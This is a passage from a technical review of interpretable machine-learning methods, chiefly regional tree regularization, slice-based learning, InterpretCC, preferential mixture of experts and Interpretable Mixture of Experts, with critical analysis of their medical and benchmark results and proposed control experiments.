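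These results warrant caution for two further reasons. First, the table gives one penalty strength per method, and Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that very careful tuning of the global penalty might recover the true shape in such a simple problem. Second, the regional penalty halved the complexity of the unpenalised network, but its trees still use 8.2 tests, about four times as many as necessary. Inside any one region, a person needs at most two tests to decide whether a point lies in the rectangle: whether it is above the lower edge and whether it is below the upper edge.

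### Four public datasets with clusters as regions

The next experiments used four datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The tasks were to predict whether a bank customer would accept an offer, whether a telescope had recorded gamma rays or background, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether a wine had a quality score of at least 5. For each dataset, Wu and colleagues trained a six-layer network three times at each of 20 penalty strengths. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds. A model that never predicts a positive scores 0.

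The regional method achieved the best test performance on all four datasets. It outperformed the global method when the trees were short, with average path lengths of 3 to 6 for the bank data, 4 to 7 for the telescope, 5 to 8 for income and 3 to 4 for wine. In this range, it was hard to produce useful models with the global or L2 penalty. As these penalties grew stronger, the F1 score soon dropped to 0 because the network predicted the same class for every example.

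Comparisons with the unpenalised network favour the method more than they should. Wu and colleagues trained every network for 500 epochs without early stopping, the common practice of ending training when performance on held-back examples stops improving, because they wanted to preserve the effects of overfitting. Most engineers would have stopped training the unpenalised network earlier. The comparison with the global tree penalty is fairer because both methods ran under the same conditions.

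The experiments used five k-means clusters per dataset as regions, rather than contexts that people recognise. The results support the claim that dividing the inputs makes it easier to find networks with short trees, but they are no evidence that the division has to come from people. They suggest that an algorithm's clusters may be good enough for this purpose, even if a reader would struggle to tell which tree to use.

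### Intensive care and HIV

The medical experiments used divisions that doctors had suggested. For intensive care, Wu and colleagues returned to the data on 11,786 patients with sepsis and predicted treatments such as ventilation, sedation and drugs that raise blood pressure. They divided the patients in two ways:

- Three regions came from the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. The cut-offs lay one standard deviation below and above the mean.
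- Five regions came from the care unit: medical, surgical, trauma surgical, cardiac non-surgical and cardiac surgical.

Under both divisions, the regional method gave the best performance over some range of low path lengths. The global penalty often left the network almost as complicated as one with no penalty, and in a few cases the network was also inaccurate. These results come from three runs at each of 20 penalty strengths. The size of the test set is unclear. In the earlier experiments on the same patients, Wu and colleagues list 7,070 for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing. Subtracting the first two from the total leaves 2,947, so 294 may be missing a digit.

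For HIV, they used the records of 53,236 patients to predict 15 outcomes, including death, progression to AIDS and whether patients kept taking their medication. Following medical advice, they divided the patients by their initial count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The four regions were below 200 cells per cubic millimetre, 200 to 300, 300 to 500, and above 500. The regional method again gave more accurate predictions with shorter trees, and the trees differed considerably between regions. Physicians who looked at some of the trees from both experiments found their logic sensible.

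Part of the simplicity may come from how the regions were chosen. The SOFA score is already informative about who will need treatment. In one example, the ventilation tree for one severity band mostly predicted no and the tree for another mostly predicted yes, so much of the prediction came from the band rather than the tests in the tree. Calculating a SOFA score also takes several measurements, which the APL doesn't count. The HIV regions similarly overlap with the outcomes, because one thing the network predicts is whether a patient's CD4 count will fall below 200, the threshold that separates the two sickest groups.

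The APL also doesn't reflect the number of trees. A model with several outcomes needs one tree per outcome in each region. With five outcomes, the intensive-care model has 15 trees for the severity bands or 25 for the care units, and the HIV model has 60. A doctor who cares about one outcome on one ward needs only one tree, but anyone checking the whole model has to read them all.

### Short trees and the network behind them

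All these comparisons measured simplicity by regional APL, which the regional method is designed to lower. This is reasonable if readers will use one tree per region, but it favours that method. The reported figure is also an average over the regions, while the penalty targets the tree with the highest APL. An average of 5 could mean five trees with an APL of 5, or four with an APL of 3 and one with an APL of 13. Reporting the highest APL would have shown more directly whether the networks were simple in every region.

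A short tree is also only useful if it describes the network well. These are the average fidelities of the regional trees:

| Dataset | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Bank | 0.892 |
| Telescope | 0.881 |
| Income | 0.910 |
| Wine | 0.876 |
| Intensive care | 0.900 |
| HIV | 0.897 |

The trees disagree with the network on roughly one prediction in ten. Wu and colleagues motivated the regional method by warning that a single tree with 95% fidelity might be too complicated to follow, but none of the regional trees' average fidelities reach 95%.

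The earlier experiments with one global tree had fidelities of 0.814 to 0.926 on five sepsis outcomes (average about 0.89) and 0.843 to 0.934 on five HIV outcomes (average about 0.90). The regional averages are almost the same, but the comparison is loose because the earlier networks had a different design and often had much longer trees. The fidelity figures therefore don't show that dividing the patients made the explanations more faithful. Testing that would require comparing global and regional trees of equal length for the same network.

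Fidelity also depends on how varied the network's predictions are. If the network predicts "no" for 90% of patients in a region, a tree with no splits that always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 0.90. To judge that figure, a reader would also need to know how often the network makes its most common prediction in that region.

Wu and colleagues think some disagreement between the tree and the network is desirable. They want the network to behave simply in most cases and to use its full flexibility on difficult ones. This may improve its predictions, but the tree is then most likely to be wrong about the patients for whom a doctor most needs an explanation.

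Disagreement between a network and its surrogate tree also matters when comparing the method with ordinary decision trees. The baseline was a separate tree trained on the real outcomes in each region, with no network involved. At the same APL, the networks reached a much higher AUC than these trees, although most of this advantage disappeared on the UCI datasets when the penalty was very strong. But the AUC measures the network's performance, while the APL measures the length of its surrogate trees, which don't make the predictions. Suppose a network is right about 90% of patients and its tree has a fidelity of 90%. For a yes-or-no outcome, one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. The tree's own accuracy could then be anywhere from 80%, if the network is right in every disagreement, to 100%, if it is wrong in every one. An ordinary tree may be less accurate than the network, but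 a person who reads it sees exactly how the model reaches every prediction.

CART may also be a weak baseline, because it chooses each split without considering later ones. Newer methods train all the splits together. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026), trees trained by gradient descent had an average error of 0.34 on a sulfur dataset, compared with 0.43 for CART. On a bicycle-hire dataset, their average error was 1.15, compared with 1.22 for CART. These results don't transfer directly to the medical tasks, because the trees predict quantities instead of yes-or-no outcomes. The trees are also harder to read than CART trees, since each test combines several features and each leaf contains a small model.

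### Computing cost and other ways to use trees

Wu and colleagues say the regional method takes little computation. On the sepsis data, an epoch took 2.4 seconds with an L2 penalty, 5.9 seconds with the global tree penalty and 6.6 seconds with the regional one. These times exclude updates to the APL predictors, each of which took another 21 seconds for the global method and 40 seconds for five regions.

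The total time therefore depends on how often the program updates the predictors. If it updates them once every 25 epochs, the regional method averages about 8 seconds per epoch. In the UCI experiments, however, it updated them every 50 training steps of 128 examples each, or once every 6,400 examples. That is several times per epoch on the datasets with more than 45,000 rows. At that rate, updating the predictors would take up most of the training time.

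Network size is a bigger obstacle than time. An APL predictor takes every parameter of the main network as input, and the six-layer network for the bank data has about 48,000. Wu and colleagues say their techniques let the global method scale to networks with hundreds of nodes, which they consider enough for many problems in healthcare. A model with billions of parameters would need a different approach.

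Other researchers avoid the APL predictor by building the tree into the model. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) describes a tree in which every test gives a probability instead of a definite answer. A patient might go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the prediction combines all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. These probabilities change smoothly, so gradient descent can train the tree directly, and a penalty can make the tree easier to interpret. The tree is both the model and its explanation, but a prediction that combines many leaves is harder to follow than a single path.

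*TreePIN²* (2026) copies a tree's splits and paths into a network and then trains all the connections. The training doesn't penalise the network for departing from the tree, so the tree may no longer describe the finished model. In both methods the splits come from the data, whereas regional tree regularization lets a person choose the regions.

### Right regions, wrong regions and no regions

When a person supplies regions, the training process gains both information about which group each patient belongs to and a penalty that pushes the network to follow a short rule within each group. Either could explain an improvement. For example, the 35 measurements in the sepsis data are vital signs and lab results, so a network might not otherwise have information about a patient's care unit. Giving every network the region's index as an extra input would separate the two explanations, because any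 remaining difference between the networks would have to come from the penalty. This control still wouldn't test whether the regions were good ones, because all the networks would receive the same regions.

To find out whether the doctors' choice of regions mattered, someone would have to train the same network on the same patients with different regions. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison in their longer paper. They used the clusters and the doctors' contexts on different datasets, and they report no run with random or deliberately wrong regions.

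An easy way to create random regions would be to group patients by the last digit of their record number. Each of the ten groups would contain a similar mix of patients, so each tree would have to describe the whole network, and the penalty would work much like the global one. If regions based on care units did no better than these random ones, the doctors' knowledge would have contributed nothing to the result.

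The method could also be tested with misplaced regions. In the five-rectangle problem, an engineer could move the border between the third and fourth regions from 3 to 3.5. The third region would then contain all of one rectangle and half of another at a different height, and the penalty would favour a single simple rule across the step. The network might still learn the step, because missing it would add prediction errors, or it might learn a boundary that is wrong for half of a rectangle. Only about 25 of the 250 training points would lie in the misplaced strip and count against the wrong boundary, and some of the training points are mislabelled.

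## Which human beliefs a division can carry into training

A doctor who chooses regions for the regional penalty is claiming that a good function follows a short rule inside each one. The rule may change between regions, because a change at the border adds nothing to the penalty. A researcher has to know this claim before testing whether the doctor's regions are right.

### What a list of regions claims

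Bayesian statistics gives an exact way to write this claim. If the prediction error is the usual log loss, minimising error plus penalty is the same as choosing the most probable function after starting from this assumption:

probability of a function before seeing the data ∝ exp(−λ × largest regional APL)

Two functions with the same largest APL therefore start out equally probable, whichever features they use.

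Suppose the invented hospital records 35 yes-or-no findings about each patient, including low oxygen and fast breathing. A one-test rule can predict yes either when a finding is present or when it is absent, so there are 70 possible rules per unit and 70 × 70 = 4,900 functions for the two units together. The correct function tests oxygen for surgical patients and breathing for medical patients. It has the same starting probability as a function that predicts ventilation for surgical patients with normal oxygen and medical patients with a rash. A doctor who could name the right finding for each unit could narrow the 4,900 functions to four, and one who also knew whether the presence or absence of each finding predicts yes could narrow them to one.

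The doctor can use this division without assuming that the two units differ. Of the 4,900 functions, 70 use the same rule in both units, and they carry the same penalty as the rest.

The penalty also measures shortness by the size of a tree that tests one feature at a time, and the doctor may judge it differently. A person can check whether oxygen is low relative to breathing rate with a single comparison, but a tree has to approximate that check with a series of cut-offs on the two features, so the penalty discourages it.

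An intensive-care specialist reviewed nine regional trees for Wu and colleagues and liked the regions because they matched his own categories of patient. He also said that mental status should be a key factor in predicting ventilation, asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the tree, and suggested new regions that combined the severity score with ventilation status. He could express only the last of these by choosing regions.

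Another specialist noticed that the global tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one. A tree with the opposite predictions would be just as short, so the penalty can't correct this.

### True and false divisions

In the hospital example, the effect of a false division depends on the penalty strength, λ. Let the prediction error be the share of patients the network gets wrong, and the total loss be that error plus the penalty. With the true division into surgical and medical patients, the correct function makes no errors and has an APL of 1 in each region, so its total loss is λ. Predicting "no" for everyone is wrong for half the patients but needs no tests, so its total loss is 0.5.

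Now suppose an engineer divides patients by whether their record number is odd or even. Both groups contain surgical and medical patients, so the correct function needs two tests in each group and has a loss of 2λ. A one-test rule such as "low oxygen" is wrong for a quarter of patients and has a loss of 0.25 + λ. Predicting no for everyone still has a loss of 0.5.

| λ | Cheapest function with the true division | Cheapest function with the false division |
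|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Correct rule (cost 0.1) | Correct rule (cost 0.2) |
| 0.3 | Correct rule (cost 0.3) | Same answer for everyone (cost 0.5) |
| 0.6 | Same answer for everyone (cost 0.5) | Same answer for everyone (cost 0.5) |

When λ is below 0.25, the false division does no harm because the data outweigh it. Between 0.25 and 0.5, only the true division preserves the correct rule. Above 0.5, even the true division fails to preserve it, because the pressure towards simplicity outweighs everything else. These results describe the functions that minimise the training objective, which gradient descent may not find.

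More training data weakens the influence of any belief, true or false. Wu and colleagues add up the errors over all training examples but keep the penalty the same, so with twice as many patients the errors count twice as much relative to the penalty. Both the harm from a false division and the benefit from a true one are greatest when examples are scarce.

A claim can also be false for only one region. Suppose a ward with 5% of the patients needs a rule with five tests, while every other ward needs one. Giving everyone on that ward the same answer adds at most 2.5 percentage points of error and cuts the largest APL from 5 to 1. This lowers the total loss if λ exceeds about 0.006. An engineer who checks only the overall accuracy may not notice the change.

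### Four ways to state more

Beliefs about features or rules need a different way into training. The table compares four methods with the regional penalty.

| Method | What a person supplies | What the person claims |
|---|---|---|
| Regional penalty | Regions | Each region has a short rule |
| Slice-based learning | Programs that pick out important cases | These cases may need different treatment |
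| Explanation penalty | Marks on features | The marked features should not affect the prediction |
| InterpretCC | Named groups of features | Each group makes sense on its own |
| Preferential mixture of experts | Complete rules | The rules are right unless the data contradict them |

### Extra capacity for important cases

Engineers often know which cases a model gets wrong without knowing the right rule for them. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect cyclists at night. The engineer writes two short programs, called slicing functions. One classifies an image as night if its pixels are dark, and the other runs an existing bicycle detector. Each picks out a subset of the data, called a slice, and slices can overlap.

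The model starts with a shared network that turns each input into a list of numbers. Each slice then gets two additions. An indicator learns to predict whether an input belongs to the slice, and an expert learns the original task from that slice's examples alone. A base expert learns from all the examples. The model scores every expert:

score = membership score + confidence of the expert's prediction

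Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the model uses to combine what the experts have learned before it makes the final prediction. If the night expert scores 3, the cyclist expert −0.5 and the base expert 3.5, their weights are about 0.37, 0.01 and 0.62. The finished model uses its own indicators instead of the slicing functions, which helps if the bicycle detector is too slow to run in a moving car.

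Chen and colleagues report improvements of up to 19.0 F1 points on individual slices and 4.6 points overall. On driving data, the improvements were up to 15.6 points on slices and 2.3 overall. For a set of language tasks, they took the slices from an independent analysis of model errors, so the belief concerned where models fail rather than how language works.

They also built an artificial problem with a mostly straight boundary between two classes and two small slices where the boundary deviates.

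| Method | Overall F1 | First slice | Second slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.6 | 52.9 | 68.8 |
| Shared network with an extra output per slice | 96.7 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Mixture with a full copy of the model per slice | 98.5 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| Slice-based learning | 97.9 | 91.2 | 81.3 |

Slice-based learning scored nearly as well as the mixture of experts with far fewer parameters. The two slices probably had only 34 and 16 test examples, since every score is a multiple of 1/34 for the first and 1/16 for the second. If so, the two methods differ by one test example in each slice. Slice-based learning's advantage over the ordinary network is much larger, at about 13 examples in the first slice.

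The model can also learn to ignore a bad slicing function. When Chen and colleagues made 80% of a function's labels noisy, the indicator gave nearly the same membership probability to every input, so the function had little influence. This protects against random mistakes more than against slices that are easy to recognise but irrelevant, such as images containing a red car. The indicator would learn to recognise these images, and the slice's expert would probably learn much the same rule as the base expert. That wastes some capacity but does little harm, because the method doesn't require the rule within a slice to be simple.

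### Marking features as irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give domain specialists a way to state which features should not affect a prediction. Their method uses input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Training then penalises the gradients of the features that a specialist has marked:

total cost = prediction error + λ × size of the gradients for marked features

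The penalty is more useful when a feature's relevance depends on the case, because an engineer could delete a feature that never matters. If a doctor marks breathing rate as irrelevant for surgical patients only, the network is penalised for responding to it in the surgical unit but can use it freely in the medical unit. This lets the doctor express a belief about each context that a list of regions could not.

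Because marks only exclude features, it takes many of them to narrow down the possible functions substantially. In the hospital with 35 findings, excluding breathing for surgical patients and oxygen for medical patients reduces the 4,900 one-test functions to 68 × 68 = 4,624. Excluding everything except the right finding in each unit leaves four functions, but a doctor who can do that already knows most of the rule.

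Marks are most useful against a known shortcut. For example, a hospital might admit its sickest patients at night, and a network could learn to predict ventilation from the time of admission. It would do well on other patients from that hospital but badly at a hospital with a different schedule. Ross and colleagues report that their models generalised much better when conditions differed between training and testing. Wu and colleagues tested their regional models on held-out parts of the same datasets, so their results can't show whether regions offer similar protection.

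Ross and colleagues also used the penalty without annotations to produce several classifiers with qualitatively different decision boundaries. A specialist could compare them and choose one, instead of listing every irrelevant feature beforehand.

A small gradient means only that slight changes have little effect, so a network trained with the penalty could ignore small changes in breathing rate and still respond to a large one. The penalty also doesn't make the model simulable. Wu and colleagues point out that a person can't work out a prediction just from a list of relevant features.

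### Grouping features by meaning

*Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) presents InterpretCC, a family of models that includes a mixture of experts built around named groups of features. A person assigns every feature to one group, and each group has its own expert, which receives only that group's features. For each input, a gate uses all the features to score the groups, and groups that score below a threshold get a weight of zero. During training, however, every group keeps some weight so that gradient descent can adjust all the experts.

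People who group features this way assume that an expert can interpret the features in one group without seeing the others. If a student's risk of failing depends on a particular combination of quiz speed and time online, an expert can learn that combination only if both features are in its group.

Swamy and colleagues want the model to support explanations that, for example, name two aspects of a student's behaviour and add that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". The experts use only the named aspects, but the gate that chooses between them reads every feature. In the extreme case, one expert could always predict a pass and another always a fail. The gate would then make the whole decision, and readers could not learn its reasons from the names of the groups. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the gate is a black box and say they designed it this way to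 keep explanations simple.

They tested three ways of grouping 45 features of students' clicks and study sessions. The model used these features from the first 40% of each of four online courses to predict whether a student would pass. The first method grouped features by the research paper they came from. The second used six patterns from research on learning, such as effort, regularity and proactivity. For the third, they asked the language model GPT-4 to act as a learning scientist and sort the features.

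The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on students who passed and the accuracy on students who failed. The spreads are standard deviations over three training runs, and the spreads in the last row are averages over the courses.

| Course | Ungrouped model | By paper | By learning pattern | By GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.8 ± 2.6 | 82.4 ± 6.3 | 82.3 ± 3.7 | 84.9 ± 7.6 |
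| Geomatics | 73.0 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.2 | 81.6 ± 0.6 | 81.2 ± 1.5 |
| Household water treatment | 73.9 ± 3.8 | 78.3 ± 1.0 | 72.3 ± 2.8 | 75.1 ± 4.2 |
| African cities | 74.9 ± 5.3 | 69.9 ± 2.9 | 72.1 ± 3.7 | 71.0 ± 2.8 |
| Published average | 76.7 ± 3.3 | 75.6 ± 2.9 | 77.6 ± 2.7 | 78.1 ± 4.0 |

Three of the published averages are half a point higher than the course scores above them give. The recalculated averages are about 76.2 for the ungrouped model, 75.1 for grouping by paper and 77.1 for grouping by learning pattern. The published GPT-4 average is correct. In both the published and recalculated figures, the averages differ by no more than three points, which is about as much as the score on a single course typically varies between runs. No grouping is best on every course, and the ungrouped model has the highest accuracy on the African cities course.

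In the geomatics course, the 12-point gap in balanced accuracy between grouping by paper and grouping by learning pattern amounts to only five or six students. The course had 452 students, and Swamy and colleagues held back 10% of them for testing. About 20 of these roughly 45 test students passed, so one more correct prediction raises the balanced accuracy by 2 to 2.5 points.

The groupings may also differ in which features they include. An earlier version of the paper, *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), lists 15 measures under the learning patterns and more than 40 under GPT-4's headings, about half of them in one group, "Interaction Patterns". If those lists are complete, a difference in accuracy could come from the extra features rather than the grouping.

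A group with a familiar name may not contain what people expect. To classify news articles, the researchers used the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. Software assigned each word to the class with the most similar meaning. In an article about a meteor shower, it assigned "stars" and "meteor" to Pure Science, and the model correctly chose the science and technology category. For another article, the model correctly predicted business news but gave high weights to Technology and Arts, which is harder to make sense of.

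The model activated the group called "Language" 18,335 times, far more often than some of the others. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the group collects words that have little to do with any Dewey class. A reader who sees that "Language" contributed to a prediction would probably think the article was about language, but the group may be closer to "miscellaneous". The grouped model was about as accurate as the ordinary one (90.4% compared with 89.9%), so readers could not tell from its accuracy that the label was misleading.

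### Putting doctors' rules first

Some domain specialists can state a rule outright. Treatment guidelines, for example, tell doctors which drugs to try first. Pradier, Zazo and colleagues (2021), in *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts*, combine such rules with a trainable classifier:

prediction(x) = ρ(x) · g(x) + (1 − ρ(x)) · f(x)

Here g is the fixed set of human rules, f is the classifier, and the gate ρ is 1 when the model uses the rules and 0 when it uses the classifier. If the rules don't cover a patient, the classifier makes the prediction.

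An ordinary mixture would use whichever expert gave fewer errors, so a flexible classifier could take over even where the rules were just as good. Pradier and colleagues prevent this by training in two stages. They first train an ordinary mixture and record its loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Then they train the gate to use the human rules as much as possible, provided that

loss ≤ (1 + ε) × loss of the ordinary mixture

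They set ε to 0.1, so if the ordinary mixture had a loss of 0.50, the second stage could raise it to 0.55 to follow the rules more often.

They tried this on two medical tasks. The first was to predict, for each of 36,780 patients with HIV, whether a new treatment would suppress the virus for at least 40 days. The second was to predict, for each of 3,865 patients with depression, whether a doctor would prescribe an antipsychotic drug. The table gives each model's AUC, and the ranges come from two training algorithms.

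| Task | Model | AUC | Reliance on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Classifier alone | 0.64 | 0% |
| HIV | Ordinary mixture | 0.69 | 53% |
| HIV | Preferential mixture | 0.74 | 62–63% |
| Depression | Classifier alone | 0.70 | 0% |
| Depression | Ordinary mixture | 0.71 | 31% |
| Depression | Preferential mixture | 0.72 | 45–48% |

The preferential mixture followed the rules more and predicted at least as well. Reliance is the average value of a gate that could take values between 0 and 1 during training, so a reliance of 62% doesn't mean the rules decided 62% of cases.

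It is not clear why the AUC for HIV rose from 0.69 to 0.74, since the second stage only limits how much the loss can increase. The doctors' rules may have kept the model from fitting noise, but the extra training could also explain the gain. One of the two algorithms keeps reducing the loss during the second stage, and Pradier and colleagues note that mixtures of experts often get stuck in poor solutions.

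The depression task shows that a model can rely on rules that are poor predictors overall. The rules predicted an antipsychotic for patients with anxiety or insomnia and none for overweight patients. On their own, they were right 49.87% of the time. The gate can still use them by choosing patients for whom they work, or for whom the classifier does no better. The low accuracy doesn't mean the guideline is bad medicine, since the task was to predict what doctors prescribed, and doctors may not have followed it.

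The gate is meant to show when not to follow the rules. It adds up weighted features, and an extra penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero. For HIV, it favoured the rules for patients who had already had many treatments, with a weight of 0.0150 ± 0.001 over ten runs. Other weights were much less stable. Pradier and colleagues say human judgement is preferable for patients with lipodystrophy, a change in body fat that HIV drugs can cause. But the weight for lipodystrophy was 0.0012 ± 0.007, so it may have had the opposite sign in some runs. For five of the ten features they list, the spread is larger than the weight.

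### Separating a belief from extra structure

All five methods change the training process as well as adding a belief. A regional penalty measures complexity in smaller groups, for example, and InterpretCC adds sub-networks. To find out how much the belief contributes, a researcher can give the same method a false belief of the same size:

effect of the belief = result with the true division − result with the false division

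effect of the structure = result with the false division − result with no division

For the regional penalty, random groups can serve as the false division. The training in the five-rectangle experiment could be repeated with five random groups of 50 points. If accuracy fell to the global method's level, the whole 8.5-point gain would be due to the true regions. If accuracy stayed the same, any five groups would have produced the gain.

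The same idea works for the other methods. For InterpretCC, the researcher would shuffle the features among the groups without changing the number of groups or their sizes. The closest published comparison groups features by the research paper that first used them instead of by what they measure. This grouping had the lowest average, but the differences were small, and features from the same paper may still belong together. For the preferential mixture, the researcher would shuffle the rules' outputs among patients. If the AUC for HIV still rose to 0.74, the doctors' rules could not be the reason.

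One random division could be unusually good or bad by chance, so the comparison needs several. If the true division were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 random ones.

Random groups are also a weak baseline, because almost any division into groups of similar cases might do better, including k-means clusters that no specialist would recognise. Showing that a doctor's knowledge adds something would require the doctor's regions to outperform an equal number of clusters of the same size on the same patients.

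The penalty strength also matters. In the hospital example with λ at 0.1, the true division and the one based on record numbers both lead to the correct rule, so an experiment at that setting would find no effect of the belief. A fair test would compare the divisions at several penalty strengths and with small training sets, which leave more than one rule plausible.

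## Regimes learned from data

Most of the methods so far need a person to supply something before training, such as a list of regions or a set of rules. Another approach is to learn the regimes during training and ask people to name them afterwards. A regime is a set of inputs, or a stretch of time, in which one rule holds. Learning regimes requires no domain specialist at the start and could reveal a division that nobody had thought of. But a learned regime, like a cluster, may fail the naming and sorting tests.

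### Regime-switching models

Economists use regime-switching models for quantities that behave differently in good times and bad. A simple version for economic growth has two equations:

growth in quarter t = μ(sₜ) + random noise

P(sₜ = j, given sₜ₋₁ = i) = pᵢⱼ

Here sₜ is the regime in quarter t, μ(sₜ) is the average growth in that regime, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from regime i to regime j. Nobody observes the regime directly. The fitting procedure searches for the averages and probabilities that make the recorded growth figures most likely, then calculates how probable each regime was in each quarter.

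Suppose growth averages 1% in one regime and −0.5% in the other, with noise that has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The high-growth regime continues into the next quarter with probability 0.9 and the low-growth regime with probability 0.75. If the probability of low growth is now 20%, it will be 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 23% next quarter, before that quarter's growth figure is known. If growth is then −0.5%, the probability of low growth rises to 48%. A second quarter at −0.5% raises it to 68%.

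In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a model of this kind for US output. The quarters it placed in the low-growth regime closely matched the recessions dated by the National Bureau of Economic Research, although the model did not use those dates. The learned regime therefore corresponds to a context people had already named. The match is not entirely independent evidence, because the bureau's committee also looks at output when it dates recessions.

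Even this regime is hard to recognise at the time. In the invented example, after two bad quarters there is still a 32% chance that the economy is in the high-growth regime. Later figures help settle the question, but they aren't available to someone who needs to know today which rule applies.

### Hidden states with a network on top

Wu and colleagues' hidden Markov model for intensive care has the same structure, with K hidden states as the regimes and hours instead of quarters. The model has a probability for each move between states and for the measurements that each state produces, and it predicts an outcome from the probabilities of the states:

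P(ventilator) = σ(w₁ · P(state 1) + … + w_K · P(state K))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A patient can move between states from hour to hour, so a state resembles a phase of illness more than a hospital unit.

The states alone may predict poorly, so Wu and colleagues add a recurrent network called a GRU to model the remaining errors. They train both parts together but apply the tree penalty only to the network. If the network's APL falls to zero, the hidden Markov model makes the predictions alone. The combined model cut the APL for ventilation from 60 to 28 at the same AUC.

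The gain is smaller for a reader, because finding the patient's state takes a calculation like the one for economic growth, but with 35 measurements per hour instead of one growth figure. Wu and colleagues point out that people can inspect the time steps in each state. A doctor could look at typical hours from a state and recognise, for example, a patient coming off sedation. However, neither the AUC nor the APL depends on whether anyone can do this.

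### How Interpretable Mixture of Experts works

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) describes a model, IME, that learns both the regimes and a readable rule for each one. These rules, called experts, are simple models such as linear equations. A gate gives every expert a weight, and the trained model predicts with only the highest-weighted expert. For time-ordered data, the gate also receives each expert's recent errors.

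The main loss compares every expert with the true value y separately:

prediction loss = −log[w₁ · exp(−(y − f₁(x))²/2) + … + wₙ · exp(−(y − fₙ(x))²/2)] + a constant

Suppose the true value is 3, one expert predicts 3, the other predicts 0, and both have a weight of 0.5. A loss based on the blended prediction of 1.5 would push both experts' predictions upwards, including the one that was already right. In IME's loss, the accurate expert contributes 0.5 × 1 and the inaccurate one only about 0.5 × 0.01. Training therefore doesn't change the accurate expert, barely changes the other, and shifts the gate towards the accurate one. This encourages each expert to specialise.

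The full training objective adds four more terms, each with an adjustable strength:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Errors by the experts that the gate favours |
| Utilisation | Experts that get little weight on average |
| Diversity | Different experts with similar outputs, and outputs that change when the input gets random noise |
| Smoothness | Gate weights that change from one time step to the next |
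| Gate accuracy | Errors in a prediction that the gate itself makes during training |

The utilisation term prevents a few experts from taking over early in training. For each expert it uses exp(−kU), where U is the expert's average weight and k is set to 1. Ismail and colleagues want every expert to handle some cases, without forcing the shares to be equal. With two experts, the penalty is 0.24 for an even split, 0.29 for a 90–10 split and 0.32 if one expert handles everything. An even split still has the lowest penalty, so the term weakly favours regimes of equal size, though real contexts may be much less even.

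Training has two stages. In the first, the experts and the gate learn together from all five terms. In the second, the experts stay fixed while the gate continues to learn from the prediction loss alone.

IME comes in four versions. The gate is either linear, so that people can read it, or a neural network. Either kind can also come with a black-box expert, an ordinary network trained beforehand. An extra gate first sends each case either to this network or to the simple experts. Ismail and colleagues separate this choice from the choice among the simple experts because a gate that compared all the experts at once would be biased towards the network. A penalty on the network's average weight controls how many cases it handles.

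### Where the accuracy comes from

Ismail and colleagues tested IME on daily sales from 1,115 shops in the Rossmann chain. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight. Soft trees are trees whose tests give probabilities.

| Model | Gate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | None | 1,499 |
| 20 linear experts | Linear | 1,299 ± 97 |
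| 20 linear experts | Neural | 671 ± 94 |
| One soft tree | None | 1,181 |
| 20 soft trees | Linear | 821 ± 85 |
| 20 soft trees | Neural | 548 ± 43 |
| Ordinary neural network | None | 458 |

The ordinary network's error is 1,042 lower than that of a single linear model. Twenty linear experts with a linear gate close 19% of this gap. Replacing the linear gate with a neural one closes another 60%, even though the experts are still linear. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the neural gate, and although a user can see exactly how the chosen expert calculates a forecast, nobody can see why the gate chose that expert.

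The readable gate does better with soft trees. It closes half the gap between one tree and the network, and the neural gate closes another 38%. But soft trees are harder to follow than linear equations, and the tests in the Rossmann trees were five levels deep.

Removing parts of the training procedure shows which of them matter on these data:

| Change | Error with linear gate | Error with neural gate |
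|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 1,299 | 671 |
| No utilisation term | 1,370 | 711 |
| No smoothness term | 1,482 | 844 |
| No gate accuracy term | 1,343 | 702 |
| No past errors | 1,339 | 745 |
| No second stage | 1,316 | 760 |

Only the smoothness term changes the results by more than the full procedure's spread, which is 97 for the linear gate and 94 for the neural one. The table omits the diversity term, which had a strength of zero in the Rossmann experiments and helped more with forecasts of several time steps.

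With the black-box expert, the model can send 43% of cases to soft trees and still have an error of 452 ± 14, about the same as the ordinary network's. The trees get the easy cases, on which the model's error was about 24, compared with 519 on the cases that went to the network. Some of the easy cases may be days when a shop was closed and sold nothing, a context any manager could name. But "cases that the network predicts better" is not a context people would recognise, and sending the hardest cases to the network leaves those forecasts without a readable explanation.

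A neural gate isn't always necessary. Ismail and colleagues compared forecasting methods for electricity use, weather and transformer temperatures over 27 combinations of dataset and time span. Ten linear experts with a linear gate had the lowest or joint-lowest error in 16 of them, compared with 14 for the neural gate. A single linear model was often close behind, so any gate may have had little room to reduce the error. For electricity use over the next 24 time steps, the mean squared error was 0.158 with either gate, 0.167 for one linear model and 0.159 for the best of the neural networks.

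### A two-expert model of electricity use

A small version of IME for electricity use shows what a fully readable result looks like. It predicts the next value from three earlier readings, written x, and the past errors of the two experts, written e₁ and e₂. The gate calculates a score for each expert:

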